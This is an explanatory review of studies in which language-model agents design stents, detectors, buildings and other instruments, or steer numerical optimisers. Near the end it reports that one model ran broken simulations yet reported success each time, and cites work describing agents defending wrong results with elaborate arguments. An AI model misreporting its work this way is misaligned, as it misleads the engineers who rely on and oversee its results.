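*Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for two particle detectors, a calorimeter and a spectrometer. The calorimeter absorbs particles to measure their energy, and the spectrometer measures their momentum from how far a magnet bends their paths. For both, the designer must choose which kinds of sensors to use and where to put them, within a limit on the total.

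Four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each proposed 350 layouts. The baseline was a design from an earlier study that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from many simulated attempts which choices earn high scores. In a hybrid version, a trust-region optimiser adjusted the sensor positions in each of the language model's layouts over 100 further steps, but couldn't change the kinds of sensor. This type of optimiser makes small moves within a region where its predictions should hold.

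The score penalises a detector for missing its targets. These cover measurement error and, for the spectrometer, also the share of particles whose momentum it measures at least roughly right. The table adds up the unweighted misses in percentage points, so a design that met every target would have a total of 0.

| Design | Calorimeter | Spectrometer |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced sensors | 15.4 | 9.4 |
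| Best language model alone | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Best language model with trust-region optimiser | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The language models removed most of the error without any training on the task, and the hybrid came close to reinforcement learning. For the calorimeter, the gap between the two is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. But a hybrid run with 100 proposals and 100 adjustment steps for each needs about 10,000 simulations, against 350 for a language model alone. The comparison also lacked a trust-region search that started from evenly spaced sensors, which would have shown how much of the hybrid's success came from the language model.

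Fine adjustment didn't always work. With gpt-oss-120b, the hybrid's best calorimeter missed its targets by 57 points, almost four times as much as a design with evenly spaced sensors. Zoccheddu and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of sensor types, which moving the sensors can't correct. The result is still odd, because the procedure keeps the best design it finds and the same model's unadjusted proposals did much better.

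### Steering a numerical optimiser

The agent can also direct the whole search without setting the design variables itself. *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (Zhang, Meng and Xu, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol in this way to design stellarators, fusion devices that hold hot plasma in a twisted magnetic field. The plasma's shape largely determines how well the device can confine it. A sum of waves describes this shape, with coarse waves for the overall form and fine waves for the detail.

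One round of the search has five steps:

1. The agent chooses a starting shape from those already computed. It may return to an old one.
2. It plans four experiments. Each plan states which waves may change, how much each requirement counts and how long the optimiser may run.
3. DESC, a plasma physics code, carries out the plans. It adjusts the sizes of the waves to reduce a weighted sum of errors, such as w₁ × symmetry error + w₂ × curvature error, where the agent has set the weights w₁ and w₂.
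4. A fixed program measures the resulting shapes and checks them against every requirement.
5. The agent reads the measurements and chooses the next starting shape.

This arrangement lets the agent accept a temporary loss. In round 17 of one 50-round search, the agent accepted a larger symmetry error in return for a more gently curved surface. It later reached a valid shape with a symmetry error 9.1 times smaller than at the start. A rule that kept only improvements in symmetry would have rejected the step in round 17.

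The main test began with 23 shapes, five of which met every requirement. After eight rounds on each shape, 19 did, and the median symmetry error had fallen by more than half. However, DESC had attempted about 24 optimisations per shape, and that many attempts would probably have improved many of the shapes under any sensible plan. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare the agent with fixed, greedy and random controllers on the same budget. The result shows that an agent can manage this kind of search, but not yet that it does so efficiently.

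### Fewer simulations for a building

The office-building study by Buonanno and colleagues did include such a control, a baseline that made random changes and used the agent's rule for accepting them. The other baselines were random search and TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation that learns where good and bad settings tend to lie. All three baselines had 300 simulations per run, six times the agent's 50.

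| Method | Simulations per run | Median final cost (million euros) | Runs within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 300 | 4.053 | 0 of 10 | – |
| TPE | 300 | 3.596 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Random changes, agent's rule | 300 | 3.557 | 5 of 10 | 192 |
| Agent with Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 |
| Agent with Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 3.526 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 |
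| Agent with Opus 5.5 | 50 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 18 |

The agent needed many fewer simulations but didn't find a much better building. Its best design costs about 8,000 euros less over 25 years than the best design found by random changes, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the cost assumptions.

The agent was faster because it chose better changes. It altered related settings together, such as the solar panels and their inverter, and used each simulation's cost breakdown. The problem also suited informed guesses, because the best design used the largest permitted solar field and battery and the highest efficiencies. An agent could therefore set a value to its limit as soon as it found that increasing it helped.

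A file of prices and technical data also helped the agent, but Opus 5.5 still found the best design in eight of ten runs without it. The model could work out much of the missing information from the simulator's reports, and some of its good choices may have come from its training.

The two failed Sonnet runs show the risk of local search. Both kept an oversized heat pump because the agent drew a conclusion early on and never retested it. The mistake added about 136,000 euros to the cost.

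An exact solver might be a stronger conventional competitor. If the equipment and its operation can be described with linear relationships and whole-number choices, such a solver can find the best design and prove that it is the best. Buonanno and colleagues didn't test one, and they don't claim that their agent would beat it.

### How much is the physics worth?

*NeutronGym* offers a way to estimate the value of prior knowledge. In one of its tasks, the agent adjusts a neutron guide, a mirrored channel that carries neutrons towards a sample. The agent has ten turns to match the beam width and angular spread of a hidden design to within 5%.

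The conventional method was coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time. The researchers also wrote down an optics formula that estimates the answer directly, and they tried it both alone and as a starting point for the search.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Small language model, untrained | 11% |
| Coordinate descent, agent's budget | 13% |
| Optics formula, no search | 28% |
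| Coordinate descent, three times the budget | 74% |
| Small language model, trained on the task | 77% |
| Optics formula, then coordinate descent, agent's budget | 81% |
| Frontier language models, no extra training | 98–99% |

The percentages cover 300 problems, except those for the frontier models, which attempted only the first 100. Coordinate descent went from 13% to 81% on the same budget when it was given the formula. Much of an agent's lead over a conventional search may therefore come from knowledge that an engineer could also give the optimiser. The frontier models still beat the search with the formula, but the researchers tried only simple optimisers, and Bayesian optimisation might have needed fewer simulations.

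Matching a target is also easier than improving a good instrument. In two other tasks, seven models had to improve published designs by at least 80% as much as the best result from a conventional search. None of them succeeded in either task. The seven included Claude Sonnet 5 but not the strongest models now available.

A fast physical model can supply some of the knowledge instead. In *AbsorbEvo*, Feng, Zhao and Yao (2026) designed materials that absorb microwaves. In each round, a language model suggested a direction, software generated 48 candidates, and a fast approximate calculation picked the one to simulate in full. With five proposals per task, the system met its targets on 19 of 24 tasks. It still met them on 15 without using the new simulation results, so screening and the initial knowledge accounted for most of its success. A general agent with the same language model but no screening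 solved six tasks, and random search solved three. This comparison didn't include a Bayesian or evolutionary optimiser.

### Sharing every stage of the search

Centaur combines a language model with CMA-ES throughout the search. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested it on 14 settings for training a small language model. CMA-ES proposes a candidate in every trial, and in 30% of trials the language model may replace it. The language model receives the centre, step size and shape of the CMA-ES distribution, the five best candidates and the last 20 trials. CMA-ES learns from every result, including those for candidates the language model chose.

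Each method had three runs, each with 24 hours of training time. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

| Method | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B choosing the settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
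| Opus 4.6 editing the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur with Qwen 0.8B | 0.9766 | 13% |
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Qwen 27B on its own did worse than random search, even though it almost never ran out of memory. It barely moved from its starting point, and its settings were spread about a fifth as widely as those of CMA-ES. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that could also change the code, matched TPE.

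With the tiny Qwen model, Centaur tied with TPE on average, but its results varied much less between runs than CMA-ES's did alone. The larger Qwen model did no better than the tiny one, so this consistency probably doesn't depend on deep knowledge of how to train language models. Centaur with Opus 4.6 led more clearly. However, three runs is a small sample, and the best single run of CMA-ES reached 0.9741.

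*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* (ICLR 2026) found a similar ranking on one synthetic function, a stretched bowl with its lowest point off-centre. With equal budgets, a language model beat random search but lost clearly to TPE, and a hybrid of TPE and the language model had the best average. This time the hybrid's results varied widely across its five runs, but a test on one function can't show how consistent hybrids are in general.

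It is also unclear whether the agent or the optimiser should go first. In Chen and colleagues' hand-over experiment, the agent began and the optimiser finished. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026), a paper on software engineering, proposes the opposite order.

### What favours each method

Meaningful variable names help an agent because it can relate them to what it learned in training. Chen and colleagues tested an agent on six practical tasks, and its average score was 0.595 with names and descriptions and 0.465 with them hidden. The hidden version also converted every setting to a number between 0 and 1, so the names may not explain the whole difference. Adding expert advice helped on some tasks but hurt on others, and lowered the average to 0.569.

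A more controlled test used unnamed functions with 12 variables, only four of which had any effect. The agent scored 0.685 with no hints and 0.872 when told which four mattered and the function's general shape. With the same description of the shape but the wrong four variables, it scored 0.682. Familiarity with a problem therefore helps only if the problem behaves as expected, which may be why the agent lost in database tuning.

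The budget matters because knowledge can replace many blind guesses. If each random guess has a 3.3% chance of success, it takes about 137 guesses to be 99% sure of at least one success. *Better Together, in the Right Order* contrasts this with a search in which each comparison correctly identifies the better half of the remaining options. Halving 137 options repeatedly leaves one after at most eight comparisons. Real problems can rarely be halved so cleanly, and a wrong comparison discards the half containing the answer, but the calculation shows how an informed search can succeed with 20 evaluations or fewer.

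A language model can use far fewer simulated steps than a systematic search but succeed much less often. In *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials*, Staley, Arbaugh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, now an obsolete model, for recipes to make niobium oxides. It succeeded in 20% of attempts on one problem and 40% on another, with about ten simulated steps per attempt. A systematic search with no knowledge of chemistry solved both problems every time, but it needed roughly 100,000 steps for one and 10 million for the other. Both methods failed on the two remaining problems.

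A larger budget lets a conventional optimiser find through simulation what the agent had from the start as prior knowledge. With three times as many simulations, coordinate descent almost matched the trained model on the neutron guide. In Redko and colleagues' tests, plain prompting didn't benefit from a larger budget in the same way.

The number of variables alone is a poor predictor of whether an agent will beat a conventional optimiser. The agent did well on the building, which had 25 variables, because it could use their meanings and change several together. Plain prompting lost on functions with only five unnamed variables. In Chen and colleagues' test of seven models, only GPT-6 Astra beat Bayesian optimisation on the database task, which had 196 named settings. Having many variables makes a problem hard for any method that must learn each one's effect from scores, and names help only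 when they show which variables to ignore.

If the formula is available, an exact or global solver may be better than either approach, as some packing problems show. Otherwise, the better choice often depends on how long each simulation takes. In the building study, the agent with Opus 5.5 typically needed 174 fewer simulations than the successful runs with random changes. At seven seconds per simulation, that saves about 20 minutes, and the calls to the language model can cost more than the computing they replace. At two hours per simulation, as in the stent study, it would save about two weeks.

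## What does one fully documented redesign show?

The stent study by Starostina and colleagues uses computationally demanding simulations, and the number of design variables far exceeds the number of simulations the budget allows. The researchers recorded every message, tool call, result and cost, so we can follow GPT-6 Astra from its first proposal to its final design.

The stent is a magnesium tube about 39 millimetres long, with five zigzag rings and eight short links between them. A doctor inserts a stent like this into the blood vessel on a deflated balloon, then inflates the balloon. This opens the zigzags and bends the metal at 60 places called crowns. Magnesium slowly dissolves in the body, so the stent isn't permanent, but magnesium alloys stretch less before they break than the metals in permanent stents. The aim was to reduce strain at the crowns without making the stent worse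 in other ways.

The agent first worked on the stent in pilot sessions, while the researchers were still developing the software and adding new design options when the agent asked for them. It then started again from the original design in a clean run, with the finished software and no information from the pilot sessions. The best score comes from the clean run, but the only check in a more complete simulation was of a design from the pilot sessions.

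### What counted as a better stent

The simulation divides the metal into about 37,000 small blocks, called elements, and calculates how much each one deforms permanently. The objective, Q, summarises these strains in three steps:

1. For each crown, average the strain of its five most strained elements.
2. Sort the 60 crowns by this average.
3. Take the 90th percentile, the level that only six crowns exceed.

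The original design has a Q of 0.1604, which is a strain of about 16%.

The single highest strain would be a simpler objective, but it depends heavily on details of the model. The model fixes the stent at three points to stop it from sliding, which adds artificial load to the crowns nearby. When the researchers moved these points to another ring, the strain in the original design's worst crown fell by 10%, while Q fell by only 1.4%. But Q ignores how far the strain in the worst six crowns exceeds the strain in the rest, so the researchers checked the worst crown separately.

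A design could lower Q while losing something the stent needs, so valid designs had to meet four limits and follow some rules about what the software could build.

| Measurement | Original | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inner diameter after the balloon deflates | 21.259 mm | At least 21.249 mm |
| Shortening as the stent expands | 1.3305 mm | At most 1.3605 mm |
| Volume of metal | 229.19 mm³ | At most 229.19 mm³ |
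| Length before expansion | 38.74 mm | At most 41 mm |

The original had almost no room to spare on anything except length, so the agent couldn't simply add metal.

Shortening was hard to measure precisely, because building and simulating the same design again could change the measured value by more than the feasibility tolerance of 0.03 millimetres. When comparing methods, the researchers therefore rejected a design only if it shortened by more than 1.5305 millimetres. The agent had only the limit of 1.3605 millimetres, and this difference affects how the first round should be interpreted.

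### How the agent changed the shape

The agent wrote text files that set the stent's dimensions. Nine shared settings control features such as the width of the struts and the length of the straight legs between crowns. Each of the 8 links has three more settings. Each of the 60 crowns has three settings for its width, tip and position, and can have up to six bumps on its edges, with four values per bump. A design can therefore have up to 9 + 8 × 3 + 60 × 27 = 1,653 values.

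A bump adds metal according to the formula

added width = a × (1 − t²)³,

where a is the height of the bump at its centre, and t goes from 0 at the centre to 1 at either end. A bump 0.10 millimetres high adds 0.042 millimetres halfway along and nothing at its ends, so it blends smoothly into the edge. A negative a removes metal.

The agent could submit up to three designs at once, giving its reasons for each and predicting the results. For each design, it received the score, the strain in every crown, and the margin on every limit. The results used the same crown names as the design files, so the agent could trace a high strain in a crown to the settings that shaped it.

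### Four loopholes

With so few simulations, a small choice about the rules can decide which method wins. Starostina and colleagues closed four loopholes in advance:

- **Changing the target.** They fixed the objective, limits and tolerances before the first call to the model. If they later judged the designs by another standard, they had to report that result separately.
- **Breaking the simulator.** A design that failed to build or simulate used up one simulation and could never be valid.
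- **Changing a percentage.** Every limit was an absolute value. A shortening of 1.33 millimetres is 3.4% of the original stent's length but only 3.2% of a 41-millimetre stent, so a percentage limit would reward a longer stent that shortens just as much. In early trials, the model did propose longer stents.
- **Counting noise as progress.** Two scores counted as different only if they were more than 0.004 apart.

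The researchers based this threshold on four designs that they rebuilt with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner. From the changes in Q, they estimated that a single score has a standard deviation of 0.0015. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0015, or about 0.002, which they doubled to get the threshold. All four rebuilt designs scored slightly worse than the originals, as one would expect when researchers pick the best of several noisy scores.

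### The clean run

The original design used one of the 15 simulations, leaving 14 for the agent. It opened with three different ideas.

| Design | Q | Inner diameter (mm) | Shortening (mm) | Agent's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1604 | 21.259 | 1.33 | Met |
| Longer legs | 0.1359 | 21.185 | 1.15 | Too narrow |
| Wider crown tips, shorter legs | 0.1667 | 21.296 | 1.43 | Shortens too much |
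| Reshaped crown edges and links | 0.1212 | 21.272 | 1.44 | Shortens too much |
| Final choice, thirteenth design | 0.1085 | 21.252 | 1.20 | Met |

Reshaping the crown edges and links cut Q by 24%, about three quarters of the run's total gain. However, that design is valid only under the looser shortening limit. The first round produced no valid improvement under the rules in the agent's instructions.

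Longer legs had greatly reduced the shortening but left the stent too narrow, while the reshaped crowns had left some diameter to spare. So over the next rounds the agent combined the two changes, making the legs 13% and then 21% longer than the original's. This brought the shortening well inside the limit and lowered the strain further.

After the first round, no single step lowered Q by more than 0.006, barely above the noise threshold of 0.004. Together, these steps lowered Q by 0.0127, about three times the threshold. The changes in the last two rounds were too small to matter. The agent's final choice, its thirteenth design, had a Q of 0.1085, 32% below the original. When the researchers rebuilt it, Q was 0.1088 and the design still met every limit.

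The improvement extended beyond the part of the distribution that Q measures. With the six crowns next to the supports excluded, the strain fell by 32% in both the worst element and the worst crown, and by 31% in the median crown. But the final inner diameter was only 0.003 millimetres above the allowed minimum. The simulation doesn't include manufacturing errors, so a real stent cut to this design could easily fall below that minimum.

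The calls to the language model cost $19. The run took 35 hours, mostly because simulation licences were short and the designs usually had to be simulated one after another.

### How a thousand values can be a few dozen choices

The agent set about 800 values in each file from its third design on, and about 1,200 from its tenth. It chose them in bulk rather than one by one, usually by dividing the crowns into two or three groups and giving every crown in a group the same shape.

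Suppose 44 crowns have no link and 16 have one, and the agent gives each group its own shape. A shape with three basic settings and two bumps of four values each takes 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 values. Writing the two shapes into all 60 crowns fills 660 entries in the file, but the agent chose only 22 values, plus the shared settings. Starostina and colleagues calculated that most of the agent's real designs take 27 to 40 values to describe this way. The final design takes more because the agent corrected 20 of its crowns individually, mostly with bumps of 0.01 to 0.02 millimetres.

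The agent therefore found a much smaller description of the problem rather than exploring 1,650 independent variables, which nobody could do with 14 proposals. An engineer could give the same groups of crowns to a conventional optimiser, but would have to think of them first. The researchers didn't test a conventional optimiser on the agent's groups, so the study doesn't show how much of the result came from choosing a good description and how much from searching well within it.

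### Did the agent use the results?

GPT-6 Astra started with some knowledge of how to improve a stent. In the first pilot session, Starostina and colleagues gave it the original design's results and asked for a single proposal. It proposed making all the struts 0.86 millimetres wide and removing the narrow crown tips, which lowered Q by 7.5%. When the results left out the strain in each crown, it proposed the same kind of change, but only about half as large. When the researchers replaced every physical description with neutral names, it moved one of the links instead, which brought no improvement and increased the shortening by 66%.

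Similar ideas had already been published. According to the review *Development and Future Trends of Protective Strategies for Magnesium Alloy Vascular Stents*, an earlier optimisation of magnesium stents had moved metal from the straight sections to the curved ones. The model may have learned the principle from work of this kind or from general mechanics.

Starostina and colleagues tested whether the agent's later decisions depended on the simulations. They replayed the clean run up to a chosen round, then let the agent continue twice with the real results and twice with results shuffled between similar crowns. The shuffled results looked plausible but put the high strains in the wrong places. Each continuation stopped after the agent had proposed its next designs.

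In the test that restarted after the first round, the agent predicted which crowns would be most strained in its new designs. When it received the real results, 12 of its 18 predictions were among the five most strained crowns in the previous simulation. When it received shuffled results, only one of 18 was, while 14 were among the five crowns that the shuffled results showed as most strained. Random picks would place about 1.5 of 18 predictions in any group of five, so the agent clearly based its predictions on the numbers it received.

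The evidence that the agent uses strain to guide its designs is weaker than the evidence that it can predict strain. In a later restart, just before the agent's best design, both continuations with real results aimed changes at the most strained crowns, while neither continuation with shuffled results did. Given shuffled results, the agent mainly changed settings shared by all the crowns instead of simply strengthening the ones the false results pointed to, and the test doesn't explain why.

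This restart also covered the final stage of the run, when the agent's corrections to individual crowns had no measurable effect on Q. The researchers didn't simulate the designs from the continuations. The test therefore shows that the agent used the detailed results, but not how much of the 32% improvement depended on them. The agent's response to exceeding the shortening limit is better evidence that feedback improved the design, but the shuffling couldn't test this because it left the overall measurements unchanged.

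The agent also became more accurate at predicting Q. Its error was between 0.010 and 0.020 in the first round and at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. Some of this improvement probably came from making smaller changes, whose effects are easier to predict.

### The comparison with Tosca

Tosca is a conventional shape optimiser used in industry. It moves about 17,600 points on the stent's surface, using a simple rule described in the Tosca Structure manual page *Objective Function for Controller-Based Shape Optimization*. It moves the surface outwards, adding metal, where the stress is above a reference value, and inwards where the stress is below it. This adjusts many points after each simulation, but it can't lengthen all the legs or change the basic proportions in one step.

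Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca with 15 simulations starting from the original stent, and again starting from the simple design with uniform struts that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in the pilot sessions. The table shows the strain in each method's best valid design relative to the original. As before, every column except Q leaves out the six crowns next to the supports.

| Method | Q | Worst element | Worst crown | Median crown |
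|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, clean run | −32% | −32% | −32% | −31% |
| Tosca from the original | −10% | +5% | −3% | −11% |
| Tosca from the agent's simple design | −20% | −17% | −21% | −20% |

Starting from the original design, Tosca reached its best score in its third simulation and then got worse. It kept lowering its own measure, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, but strain built up in small patches around the links and supports that the researchers had set it not to change.

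Tosca had more room to improve the agent's simple design. It lowered Q by a further 14%, or 12% when the researchers measured the starting and final designs on fresh meshes (new divisions of the metal into elements). Tosca moved metal from the legs to the crowns, which the agent couldn't do because its settings required each leg to be as wide as its crown. Tosca could therefore improve a stent well once the agent had corrected the stent's proportions.

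Tosca may have performed less well because it was set to reduce stress, while the agent's objective was strain. Once the metal stretches beyond the available test data, the simulation keeps stress constant, so stress can't show which places are getting worse. Tosca Structure's *Highly Nonlinear Shape Optimization* recommends caution with stress for this reason, and most analysts use strain for parts that deform permanently. The researchers tried two set-ups that targeted strain and included more of the limits, but neither beat the original in the simulations they ran.

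The loading may also have suited Tosca badly. Its manual gives the example of a beam bent by a fixed distance, where adding metal makes the beam stiffer and so raises the stress instead of lowering it. The stent is similar, because the simulated balloon always opens to the same diameter. This can't be the whole problem, since Tosca did well under the same loading when it started from the agent's simple design. Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might get better results from the original design with another set-up. Their comparison shows that the agent beat Tosca's standard settings on this stent, which is a narrower result than beating industrial shape optimisation.

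### Two smaller problems

Conventional methods came closer on problems with fewer variables. One such problem, an example that comes with Tosca, was to reshape the hole in a flat plate to minimize the highest stress at the hole's edge. Each method had 15 simulations, including one of the original circular hole.

| Method | Reduction in peak stress |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, three runs | 46–47% |
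| GPT-6 Astra, three runs | 40–45% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, three runs | 33–40% |
| Mistral Large 4, three runs | 27–39% |
| Tosca | 36% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 27% |

Agents beat Tosca in nine of the 12 runs. Most of the comparison used a finer mesh than Tosca had used for its search, which gave the agents an advantage. When the agents also used Tosca's coarse mesh, they still won seven of ten runs. Bayesian optimisation could change only the width and height of the hole, so it could make only ellipses, while the agents could change up to 26 values. Its result reflects this restriction more than the quality of its search.

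In the other problem, every method worked with the same four values, which set the shape of a single crown. With 12 new simulations, Bayesian optimisation reduced the strain by 8.6% to 15.4% over five runs, with a median of 10.2%. The nine language-model sessions that used all their simulations reduced it by 10.1% to 22.3%. Before running the conventional methods, the researchers decided to count a model as better only if it beat the median Bayesian result in at least two of three sessions. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro met this standard. GPT-6 Astra achieved a 19.3% reduction but had only one session.

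Even here, the language models had information that Bayesian optimisation lacked about where along the crown the strain was highest. Another ten sessions ended early because they reached a spending cap or the model returned empty replies, and none of these reduced the strain by more than 6.2%. The range for the complete sessions therefore overstates how dependable the agents were.

### The high-fidelity check

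The reduced model used in the search leaves out crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto its balloon. Crimping bends the crowns one way before the balloon bends them back, and magnesium behaves differently when compressed than when stretched.

Starostina and colleagues therefore had one of the pilot designs tested in the high-fidelity model. Dirk Steglich, one of the two researchers who had built the model, ran the simulations, and the agent never saw them. The model tracks tiny holes that open inside the metal as it deforms. Where these holes reach 0.3% of the volume, they start to merge and the metal begins to fail.

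| Measure | Pilot design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strain | 14% lower |
| Strain in the worst crown | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot | 63% lower (holes fill 1.2% of the volume, against 3.4%) |
| Stent diameter when the worst spot begins to fail | 16.1 mm, against 15.2 mm |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 8.6%, against 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | About 16% higher |

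The agent reduced the worst strains, where the original design was weakest, by spreading the deformation over more of the stent. However, more of the pilot design's metal passed the damage threshold, and Q doesn't penalise moderate damage in many places. The objective also didn't include crimping force. At full crimp, the tips of some facing crowns touched, which the reduced model couldn't have revealed.

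This design improved Q by 25% in the reduced model, but the corresponding strain in the high-fidelity model improved by 14%, a little over half as much. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from crimping, because the high-fidelity simulations also used a different magnesium alloy. That alloy is a severe test because it accumulates damage quickly. Even in the agent's design, the worst spot began to fail at a diameter of 16.1 millimetres, well before the stent reached its full diameter of about 23 millimetres.

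Most importantly, this check covered the pilot design, not the clean run's final design, which had the 32% improvement. The clean run's design has longer legs than the original and struts of about the original width, while the pilot design has much thinner struts, 0.78 millimetres wide instead of 0.96. The two could behave quite differently during crimping, and nobody has reported a high-fidelity simulation of the clean run's design. The check shows that one design the agent found kept a real advantage in a better model, which makes it more plausible that others would too.

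### What a physical test would add

Nobody has made either of the agent's stents, but an earlier project with a conventional optimiser gives an idea of what testing them would involve. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *In vivo and in vitro evaluation of a biodegradable magnesium vascular stent*, included crimping in a simplified simulation and improved the shape over 72 iterations. They then laser-cut the stents, expanded them on balloons, and measured how much they shortened and how well they resisted pressure. They also implanted coated versions in 12 rabbits and followed them for up to five months.

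The simulation correctly predicted that the new shape would be stronger, but it overestimated the strength of both designs by about 15%. It predicted 110 kilopascals for the new stent, and the measured value was 97. A simulation can therefore rank two designs correctly and still be wrong about whether either is strong enough. The researchers concluded that engineers still need physical measurements of strength.

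Starostina and colleagues completed only one clean run, with one language model, so we also don't know how often the agent would succeed. The pilot sessions reached a 26% improvement, which gives some further support, but the researchers were changing the software at the time. The original stent was an openly published research design, and a commercial stent that experts had already refined might leave much less to improve.

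### Who writes the simulation?

In the stent study, people chose the material, supports, loads, objective and limits, and wrote the code that turned the agent's files into shapes. The agent searched for designs within that setup. Starostina and colleagues deliberately divided the work this way after testing whether language models could write a simulation themselves.

The test used a metal bar stretched by a pulling force. The models had to find the five widths that would strain the bar least without using more metal or reducing the force. The best answer is a uniform width, so the researchers could easily check the results. Each model received a plain-language description of the problem and had to write the simulation, objective and constraints before starting the search.

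GPT-6 Astra and four other models wrote a correct set-up in ten of 11 sessions and found the best bar in nine of those ten. Qwen 3.5 wrote a correct set-up in only one of nine sessions. In five others, its starting design never ran, partly because the software at first didn't pass on the simulator's error messages properly. The remaining three are more worrying because the simulations ran and the model reported success each time, despite errors in the set-up. In one, the material could not deform permanently. In another, the pulling force was zero, and in the third there was no strain.

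A wrong set-up that runs is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the search can then optimise the wrong problem with accurate calculations. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes similar errors that can go unnoticed even when the simulation finishes, such as assigning a suitable material to the wrong part of a model. Asking the agent to check its work may not help. According to *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), an agent can defend an incorrect result with consistent and sophisticated physical arguments, and further questions may only produce a more elaborate defence.

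*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) measured how common such errors are on a set of mechanical engineering tasks. The eight best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, failed to produce a working simulation in 9.9% of tasks on average. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained a physical or geometric error that was hard to detect. The best proprietary model also found human errors in the task descriptions and reference solutions, about as many as it made itself on the two easier levels of the test.

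## Who deserves the credit when a search sets a mathematical record?

In the stent study, people wrote the simulation and an agent searched within it, but a single 35-hour run couldn't show how much each contributed to the result. Mathematics offers better evidence because the goal of many open problems is to find an object that a short program can check quickly. Researchers can therefore change one part of a system, keep the rest, and see whether it still reaches the record.

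The problem statement, the prompt, the language model, the search procedure around the model, and the numerical solver that the model's programs call can all contribute to a record.

### How code evolution works

In code evolution, a language model keeps rewriting programs and an evaluator scores what they produce. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's version of the loop:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a function that scores any solution.
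2. The software draws a parent program from a store of earlier ones, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the person has provided, such as equations or a research paper.
4. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent program and gives the text that should replace it.
5. The software applies the edits and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores the result.
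6. The new program can join the store and become a parent in turn.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 forerunner, worked similarly but evolved only 10 to 20 lines of code. It used millions of samples from a small model and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, and it does better with a stronger model. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

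These systems differ most in how they choose parents. Always choosing the best program would be hill climbing. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, an open system from the company Sakana AI, give each program a weight:

weight = quality / (1 + number of children),

where quality runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 for a program with the median score. A median program with no children has a weight of 0.5. A much better program with a quality of 0.9 and four children has a weight of 0.9 / 5 = 0.18, so the search is almost three times as likely to pick the median one. This steers the search towards programs that the model hasn't yet tried to improve.

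### Twenty-six circles in a square

A common test for these systems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The circles may differ in size. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the task is to maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆ under two conditions:

- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, which keeps every circle inside the square.
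- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for each of the 325 pairs, which stops the circles from overlapping.

Consider the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A five-by-five grid of circles of radius 0.1 gives a sum of 2.5, and a 26th circle of radius 0.041 fits into one of the gaps, which brings the sum to 2.541. The best result before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve then reached 2.63598 after trying only 150 programs. With differences this small, the comparison can depend on the feasibility tolerance, which is how far circles may overlap or extend past the square and still be accepted.

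ShinkaEvolve's best program computes the answer rather than storing it as a list of 78 numbers. It arranges the circles in a spiral, moves them around by simulated annealing, and refines the result with SLSQP, a standard numerical solver that follows gradients while respecting constraints. The language model chose and combined these methods, but a solver that people wrote long before did much of the numerical work.

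### Is the search procedure needed?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems.

The first baseline, independent sampling, gives the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, starts with a batch of 20 programs. For each program in the next batch, it shows the model three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully, along with their results. It starts afresh after ten batches. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs during the search.

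Each method had $20 of model calls per problem. All used Gemini 2.5 models, now well out of date, and the same short prompt without expert advice. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
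|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
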